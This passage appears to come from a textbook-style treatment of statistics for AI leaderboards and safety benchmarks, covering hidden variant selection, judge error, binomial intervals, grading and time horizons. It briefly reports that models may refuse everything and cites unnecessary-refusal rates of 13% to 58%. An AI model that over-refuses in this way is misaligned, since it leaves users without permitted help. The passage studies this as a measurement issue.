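Developers can also influence a ranking by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena let some companies do this privately. They collected about 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025 and identified among them 27 private variants from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

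This is the winner's curse within one company. Suppose a developer submits 27 equally good variants and each receives 3,000 votes. Each rating then has a standard error of about 6 points, by the formula given earlier for Arena's intervals. The highest of 27 independent ratings is on average about two standard errors above the true value, so the published rating would be about 13 points too high.

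Singh and colleagues simulated larger gains, which they describe as about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these figures depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differed. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, shrinking to nothing as new votes arrived. The objection is sound, but 11 points would still have lifted the tenth-place model to fourth on the November 2026 leaderboard described earlier.

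If the variants' true ratings differ, part of the gain from choosing the highest-scoring one is real. The real share is the partial-pooling weight w given earlier, with τ as the spread of those true ratings. With τ at 10 points and the same 3,000 votes, the highest-scoring of 27 variants would appear about 24 points above the average variant. About 17 of those points would reflect a better model, and 7 would be luck. LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is good, which is a fair defence of only the real part of the gain.

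Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B to LMArena under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that their confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, since the gap is only about 1.1 standard errors, but a developer can exploit this noise by submitting multiple copies and keeping the highest score.

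An outsider rarely knows how many variants a company tried. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, therefore calculate how many a published lead could survive. With n independent tries, a lead over a fixed rival must exceed c standard errors, where

Φ(c)ⁿ = 0.95

The threshold c is 1.64 for a single try and 2.90 for 27 tries. Variants of one model tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so a high score by luck is less likely among them than among the same number of independent variants. In the scenarios that Yang and Chen consider, 27 related variants are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones, which lowers c to between 2.3 and 2.8.

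They applied this to 394 neighbouring pairs on the first Open LLM Leaderboard. Only three leads passed even the single-try test, and the median lead was 0.17 standard errors. The data therefore did not support the order of most neighbours even before accounting for hidden variants, so hidden variants matter only for the few clear leads. The first-place model led by 2.61 standard errors, which would still be enough after 27 tries only if the variants' scores had a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for other estimated quantities. The third-place model's lead would no longer be supported if its developer had tried just three variants.

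Estimating that correlation is difficult even for a known family of models. For five versions of Qwen2.5, Yang and Chen found a correlation of about 0.90 when they pooled all the tasks, but 0.46 for the average score that a leaderboard would rank by. The average gives the set of 1,319 maths problems the same weight as the set of 14,042 MMLU questions, so most of its noise comes from the maths set, on which the versions were less alike.

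Arena has since changed some of its rules, first after the release of Llama 4 in April 2025. Arena wrote in a statement that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was customized to appeal to voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer that gives the public early access to a model on Arena must now confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two differ. Arena also keeps a public list of models it has retired from voting. Singh and colleagues had recommended this after counting 205 models that had disappeared while only 47 appeared on the official list.

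Arena did not adopt their two main proposals, to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants can be tested at once, for example to three. Developers may still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw the ones they don't want. Arena now marks the rating of a model it tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This removes the bias completely only if the final rating leaves out the earlier votes. If Arena pooled 3,000 pre-release votes with 2,000 later ones, an initial excess of 13 points would still be about 8.

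Leaderboard operators can drop earlier votes. In July 2026, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four of its leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards.

### Averages and ranges across settings

An operator that tests models under several settings can publish either the average result or the range of ranks. Suppose the five example models take the same 400 tasks in three ways:

| Model | Letters | Digits | Likelihood | Average | Range of ranks |
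|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74 | 66 | 60 | 66.7 | 1 to 3 |
| B | 72 | 70 | 61 | 67.7 | 1 to 2 |
| C | 71 | 69 | 66 | 68.7 | 1 to 3 |
| D | 66 | 62 | 59 | 62.3 | 4 |
| E | 58 | 57 | 50 | 55.0 | 5 |

C has the highest average, although it leads in only one setting. Without the likelihood setting, B would rank first. An average therefore depends on which settings the operator includes and how the operator weights them. In Parupudi's study, a plain average over all 26 settings would give likelihood scoring a weight of only 8%.

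Averaging makes most sense for details that no user cares about, such as the order of the options or which of several identical judge runs came first. It reduces their effect, just as averaging over prompt wordings does. A range is better for choices that change what the test measures, such as the scoring method or the judge's instructions. A buyer who already knows how their software will use the model should use the results from the closest setting instead of either summary.

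A range can only widen as the operator adds settings, and a single odd setting can determine it, as likelihood scoring did for mixtral-8x7b. The operator should therefore choose the settings before seeing any results and publish the ranking for each one. The share of settings in which each model leads is also informative if the margins appear beside it. Parupudi's models lead in 16, 8, 1 and 1 of the 26 settings, and the margins show that the last two leads are close to ties.

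The range in the table also leaves out sampling error. To include it, the operator can compute a rank interval for each setting, then publish the lowest and highest ranks from any of them. If each interval has 95% coverage, the combined range contains the model's true rank in any given setting at least 95% of the time. Covering the true ranks in all the settings at once would require a stricter error rate in each.

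Testing every combination would be expensive, but a few well-chosen settings would capture most of the variation. Parupudi's results suggest varying the scoring method first and the prompt format second. For judges, Yorke recommends trying a small set of alternative setups and rerunning each one unchanged to show how much of the difference is noise.

Neither summary can show variants that a developer tested and discarded. The operator would have to disclose them by publishing the number of private variants beside each rating. Readers could then apply a threshold like Yang and Chen's.

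## Ranking models by safety

A safety benchmark usually gives a model requests that it should refuse, such as one for help with fraud, and a judge marks each answer as harmful or harmless. Operators then rank models by harmful rate, the share of answers marked harmful, with the lowest first. Good models seldom fail, so only a few harmful answers separate them, and the judge's mistakes can outnumber the real failures.

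A buyer who wrongly rejects a safe model may end up with a somewhat worse or more expensive one, but a hospital that wrongly accepts an unsafe model may expose patients to serious harm. A safety ranking therefore needs to show each model's score and how unsafe the model could be.

### When failures are rare

The ordinary standard error breaks down for rare failures. If a model fails none of 300 tasks, the formula √(p(1 − p)/n) gives an error of zero, as if the test had proved that the model never fails. Two other intervals avoid this. The Wilson interval, which appeared earlier with model F, is

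( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

with z = 1.96 for 95%. The exact binomial interval uses the binomial probabilities directly. Its upper limit is the true rate at which a result this good or better would have only a 2.5% chance.

| Failures in 300 tasks | Ordinary interval | Wilson | Exact binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0% | 0 to 1.26% | 0 to 1.22% |
| 3 | −0.13 to 2.13% | 0.34 to 2.90% | 0.21 to 2.89% |

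The exact interval always has at least 95% coverage. The Wilson interval can have less when the true rate is close to zero, because a single failure is enough to exclude very low rates. If the true rate is just under 0.06%, a model has a 16% chance of failing at least one of 300 tasks, so coverage drops to 84%. This error makes a model look less safe than it is, which matters less for safety than making it look safer than it is.

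Someone deciding whether to use a model mostly needs the upper limit on its failure rate, p. If the model has no failures in n tasks, the one-sided 95% limit is the p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is roughly 3/n. After 300 tasks with no failures, the limit is about 1%, or 10,000 harmful answers per million such requests.

Now suppose one model fails none of 300 tasks and another fails three. If the models were equally safe, the chance that all three failures would belong to the second model is

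(300 × 299 × 298) / (600 × 599 × 598) = 0.124

Doubling this to allow for either model being the one with the failures gives a p-value of about 0.25. Pairing doesn't help, because the models share no failures that could cancel out, and the paired test also gives 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25. The second model would need six failures against none for the difference to be significant, or nine if the evaluator were comparing all ten pairs among five models.

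Short tests also produce ties for first place. If twenty models each have a true harmful rate of 1% and attempt 100 tasks, about seven of them will show no failures. Distinguishing a model with a rate of 0.5% from one with a rate of 1% takes about 4,700 tasks per model at 80% power without pairing.

### How judge errors reverse an order

These calculations assume the judge is always right. Suppose model G gives harmful answers to 4% of requests and model H to 6%. The judge catches 80% of the harmful answers from either model, but it clears 95% of G's harmless answers and 97% of H's.

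| Share of all answers | G | H |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| Harmful and flagged | 3.2% | 4.8% |
| Harmless but flagged | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| Total flagged | 8.0% | 7.6% |

H now looks safer, although its true harmful rate is 50% higher than G's. More tasks would make the mistake worse. With about 80,000 answers from each model, a significance test would usually show G to be more harmful.

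The small difference in how often the judge clears harmless answers has a large effect because nearly all the answers are harmless. The problem grows as models give fewer harmful answers. If only 0.1% of answers were truly harmful, a judge that clears 99% of harmless answers and catches 80% of harmful ones would flag 1.1% of all answers, and over nine in ten of those flags would be wrong.

If the evaluator knows the judge's error rates, the true rate follows from

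true rate = ( flagged rate + specificity − 1 ) / ( sensitivity + specificity − 1 )

where sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and specificity is the share of harmless answers that it clears. For G this gives (0.08 − 0.05)/0.75, or 4%, and for H it gives 6%. The evaluator has to measure the error rates separately for each model. Using 96% specificity for both would give 5.3% for G and 4.8% for H, which is still the wrong order. A correction with the same error rates for every model can never change a ranking, provided the judge does better than chance, because it stretches and shifts all the rates alike.

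Judges' error rates appear to vary with the style of the answers. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) cites a study in which small changes in style raised the share of harmful answers that judges missed by up to 24 percentage points. A model that explains its refusals at length may similarly have more of them wrongly marked as harmful than one that refuses in a sentence.

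Measuring the judge's error rates requires human labels, which add uncertainty. Suppose the judge marks 1,000 answers from each model, and people check it on another 200 harmless and 50 harmful answers from each. The corrected gap between G and H is 2 points on average, but its standard error is 3.0 points, so it's still unclear which model is safer. About two thirds of that variance comes from uncertainty about specificity.

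Human labels on 250 random answers from G would estimate its harmful rate with a standard error of 1.2 points, without any judge. The correction above, with the same number of labels, has a standard error of 2.3 points. An evaluator who can collect human labels on a random sample should therefore start from those labels and use the judge's verdicts to refine the estimate, as prediction-powered ranking does with votes. The correction is more useful when the evaluator has good reason to think that the judge's error rates from an earlier study still apply.

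### Twelve wordings for one judge

The judge's instructions can also change the harmful rate. In April 2026, Zhang had a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the same answers under 12 differently worded sets of instructions. The answers came from six models responding to the 400 harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark. All 12 sets used the same definition of harm, but half asked the judge to break each answer into claims and half asked for one overall verdict. Within each half, some sets gave the judge an expert persona.

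| Model | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate | Places, ties aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 3 to 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 3 to 5 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 4 to 5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 6 |

DeepSeek's rate nearly tripled from one wording to another, but it ranked last under every wording. Only two of the 15 pairs of models changed order. GLM-5 beat Claude Sonnet under two wordings and lost under nine, and Claude Sonnet beat Kimi under one. Kendall's tau averaged 0.89, so any two wordings disagreed, on average, about the order of less than one pair.

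The order held because a stricter wording raised most of the rates together. In all four groups of instructions, the third version gave the highest rates for nearly every model, although Zhang had written the versions to mean the same thing. Comparing rates from different wordings could still badly mislead a reader, since DeepSeek's 13.3% under one wording looks better than Kimi's 17.7% under another.

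The harmful rate on the 100 copyright tasks varied by 39.6 points between wordings, compared with 5.4 points or less in every other category. Copyright tasks make up a quarter of the benchmark, so they account for about 10 of the 12 points by which the six models' average rate varied. The definition of harm, specific information that enables the harmful behaviour, probably fits a request for song lyrics less well than a request for help with a cyberattack. A buyer worried about dangerous information should look at the categories separately.

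MiniMax's first place is less secure than it looks, although Zhang calls it stable. When Zhang resampled the 400 tasks, the ranking of MiniMax and GPT-4.1 differed between at least two of the 12 instruction wordings in 51.5% of resamples. This measure is strict, because one wording that differs from the rest is enough, and the two models tied under one wording. MiniMax still led by at least 3.6 points every time the instructions asked for an overall verdict.

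Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which wording is most accurate. The judge was also one of the six models, and may have scored its own answers more leniently or harshly than the others. In a second experiment, with three judge models, the average tau fell to 0.74, so about 13% of pairs changed order. GLM-5 flagged the most answers, but it was also the only judge to use the third wordings, which had raised the rates with Claude Sonnet too. The larger disagreement therefore can't be attributed to the judge models alone.

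### Five benchmarks with their parts exchanged

Safety benchmarks differ in both their requests and their scorers, meaning the judge model, its instructions and its scale. To separate the two effects, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, applied the scorers from five benchmarks to the requests from all five, and tested 13 open-weight models on the 25 combinations. Each model answered each request once and all five scorers marked that same answer, so differences between scorers do not come from random variation in the models' answers.

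One scorer was useless for ranking. It flagged 97.4% of answers to its own benchmark's requests, while the other four flagged between 12 and 45% of answers to the same requests. A scorer that flags nearly everything has a specificity near zero, which makes the denominator in the correction formula near zero too, so the flagged rate is almost no help in estimating the true rate. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left this scorer out when they compared ranks.

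Across the remaining conditions, the models at the extremes barely changed rank. Gemma-2-IT was always among the three safest, and two models altered to stop them refusing were always among the four least safe. The seven models in the middle had rank standard deviations between 1.30 and 2.57. The least stable, a general model adapted for finance, ranged over nine of the 13 positions.

Some of this movement is probably sampling error, and a rank interval for each condition would show how much. The stability at the extremes is less impressive than it sounds, because nearly any benchmark would detect that a model no longer refuses. Buyers are more likely to be choosing between models like those in the middle.

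Changing the scorer moved the rate of harmful answers more than changing the requests did, with median standard deviations of 15.5 and 9.9 points. The scorer had the larger effect for 8 of the 13 models, and the p-value was 0.05, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive. They also found that the JailbreakBench scorer, which looks for specific harmful details, gave the steadiest rates across sets of requests, and they attribute this to its strict standard. Another reason may be that it flags few answers, since rates near zero have less room to vary.

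Agreement between benchmarks depended heavily on the type of harm. The table gives average Spearman correlations between model rankings. A category passes the researchers' test if its rankings from different benchmarks correlate more strongly with each other than with the same benchmark's rankings for other categories.

| Category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark |
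|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Only four of the ten categories passed, three of them by less than 0.01, so the passes are hard to tell apart from the narrow failures. The last three rows, with their low correlations, failed much more clearly. Whether one model is judged safer than another on privacy depends largely on whose definition of a privacy violation the evaluator used. Many of the disputed answers discussed a sensitive topic without giving practical help, or refused and then explained at length.

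Two safety benchmarks could correlate highly because both partly measure general capability. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite earlier work by Ren and colleagues in which many safety scores rose and fell with capability. A model can also produce no harmful responses by refusing everything, so a safety ranking needs a measure of unnecessary refusals beside it. These refusal rates vary by benchmark too, ranging from 13% to 58% for the same model in another study that Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite.

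*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found that rankings based on attack success rates also depend on the evaluator and the test settings.

### Grades against a reference system

An operator can avoid ranking close models by giving them grades. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, does this by comparing each system with a reference system. These are the rules of version 1.0, released in December 2024, with an example in which 2% of the reference system's answers are violations:

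| Grade | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% violations | Under 0.1% |
| Very Good | Under half the reference rate | 0.1 to 1% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | 1 to 3% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate | 3 to 6% |
| Poor | Over 3 times the reference rate | Over 6% |

New competitors can change a model's win rate but not its grade, and models with the same grade are not ranked against each other. But the grade is still uncertain for a model near a boundary between grades. In the example, a model with a true failure rate of exactly 1% would have a 46% chance of getting a Very Good on 1,000 tasks and would otherwise get a Good. The top grade is especially demanding, because an evaluator would need about 3,000 tasks without a single failure to show with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is below 0.1%.

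Judge errors affect grades differently from ranks. If the judge misses the same share of harmful answers from the model and the reference, the ratio of their measured harmful-answer rates doesn't change. But false alarms pull the ratio towards 1. Suppose 1% of a model's answers and 4% of the reference's are harmful. A judge that catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones would flag 5.8% of the model's answers and 8.0% of the reference's. The ratio would rise from 0.25 to 0.72, which would lower the model's grade from Very Good to Good.

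### Testing against a threshold

If a regulator or buyer only needs to know whether a model is safe enough, the evaluator can set a maximum harmful rate and accept the model only if the upper one-sided 95% limit on its rate is below that maximum. Under this rule, the model must be shown to be safe, so a short or noisy test leads to rejection. If the evaluator instead rejected models only when the lower limit was above the maximum, a developer could pass by testing as little as possible.

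For a maximum of 1%, the exact binomial calculation gives these requirements:

| Failures allowed | Tasks needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% |

Even a model with half the permitted rate fails the shortest test more than 75% of the time. A developer with a safe model therefore has a reason to pay for a longer test. As with rank intervals, the 5% error rate holds only if the evaluator fixes the number of tasks in advance.

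Thresholds for dangerous capabilities work the same way, except that a high score is the worrying result. Luettgau and colleagues discuss a rule that treats a model as a concern once it answers 25% of a benchmark correctly. They note that few people would call 24.9% harmless and 25.1% risky, and that point estimates are no help in such close cases. With 200 tasks, an evaluator could conclude that a model is below the threshold if it solved 39 or fewer, and above it if it solved 61 or more. If it solved between 40 and 60, the evaluator could conclude neither and would need a default rule. A cautious rule would treat the model as dangerous until a longer test showed it was below the threshold.

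A stricter judge can change which models pass a safety threshold without changing their ranking. If the maximum harmful rate were 20%, DeepSeek V3 would pass under three of the 12 wordings of the judge's instructions in Zhang's results and fail under the other nine, although it ranked last under all 12. Operators who use a threshold should therefore specify the judge's instructions along with it, and check both against human labels.

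### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a capability that could become dangerous, the ability to complete long tasks without help. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that the model should complete half the time. METR runs each model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

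P(success) = 1 / ( 1 + (t / h)^β )

where t is how long the task takes a human expert, h is the time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower limit is barely above the estimate for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, which was about five hours and is itself uncertain. The upper limit is so high because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which leaves little evidence of where its ability ends. METR's David Rein also stressed how noisy the estimate is, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

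The remedy is to test models on longer tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This narrowed the intervals for recent models, but by May METR had warned that the suite's measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

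Whether neighbouring models separate depends on the ratio of their horizons. A March note from METR (2026) says that the intervals often extend by a factor of 2 in both directions. For two models with intervals of that width, the ratio needed for a significant difference would be:

| Comparison | Ratio needed |
|---|---|
| Intervals must not overlap | 4.0 |
| Difference tested, errors independent | 2.7 |
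| Difference tested, errors with a correlation of 0.5 | 2.0 |

The last row is the most relevant because the models attempt the same tasks. At the current pace, leading models released 3.6 months apart would differ by about a factor of 2, which is roughly the smallest difference that would separate them. Models released in the same month would usually be too close to separate. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 differ by a factor of 2.4, but the interval for Opus 4.6 is much wider than a factor of 2, so even a paired test might not separate them. METR publishes its raw data, so an analyst could resample the tasks and compute an interval for the ratio directly.

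The choice of curve can matter as much as the tasks. METR's note explains that the logistic curve is very sensitive to failures on very easy tasks. A few such failures make the curve shallower, which tends to raise the 50% horizon and lower the 80% horizon, the task length at which a model should succeed 80% of the time. One correction to the fit shortened the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

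The two horizons can also rank models differently. Suppose one model has a 50% horizon of 10 hours with β = 0.6, and another has one of 8 hours with β = 1. Their 80% horizons are about 1 hour and 2 hours, so the order reverses. An evaluator worried about a single success at a harmful task would look at the 50% horizon, or a horizon at a lower success rate. The 80% horizon suits an evaluator worried about long operations in which every step has to work.

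Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models with a flexible curve instead of a straight line in the logarithm of the time humans take. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A jump in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. If all the models share the same curve, the refit changes the meaning of the gaps between them but not their order.

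Errors in the human times also matter more for thresholds than for ranks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that intervals widen by 14% when they include the uncertainty in how long people take. If the human times were all off in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon could move by a factor of 2.3. The models would keep their order, but a model measured at 12 hours could really be at 5 or 28, so a policy that restricts models above 20 hours could wrongly leave it unrestricted.

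### Ordering by the pessimistic limit

An operator who wants a single cautious list can rank models by the upper limit of each one's harmful rate. The four models below attempted different numbers of tasks.

| Model | Failures | Observed rate | Upper 80% limit | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0 of 100 | 0% | 1.60% | 2.95% |
| K | 0 of 300 | 0% | 0.54% | 0.99% |
| L | 3 of 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.18% | 0.26% |
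| M | 15 of 3,000 | 0.5% | 0.64% | 0.77% |

J and K tie for first by observed failure rate because neither failed. Ranking by the 95% limit gives the order L, M, K, J, which puts M above both of them even though it failed 15 times. At the 80% limit, K ranks above M.

An operator can choose which limit to use by judging how much worse it is to underestimate a harmful rate than to overestimate it. Suppose each percentage point of underestimation is k times as bad as each point of overestimation. Then the estimate with the lowest expected loss is the value that the true rate has a k/(k + 1) probability of being below. With a nearly flat prior, this is close to the upper limit at that level. A 95% limit therefore makes sense if underestimation is 19 times as bad, and an 80% limit if it is 4 times as bad. The level plays the same role as the optimism setting in a fuzzy index, but an operator can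 justify it by the relative harm of the two errors.

Ranking by this limit makes sense when someone has to choose a model now, cannot order more tests, and a harmful failure would be hard to undo. A hospital choosing among the four should prefer L, and has a good reason to prefer M to J. The ranking also gives developers a reason to test more, since a safe model's limit falls as it completes more tasks.

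The same list would mislead readers about which models are safest. J may well be the safest of the four, and ranks last only because its testing stopped after 100 tasks. The list would also penalize a model released last week, or one from a small developer that can't afford 3,000 tasks. Simultaneous rank intervals are better for claims about which model is safer, and they would show that J's rank is very uncertain.

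The operator can remove most of the penalty by giving every model the same number of tasks. Where that is impossible, the table should show the number of tasks beside each limit and mark a model like J as insufficiently tested, so that readers don't mistake a short test for a poor record.
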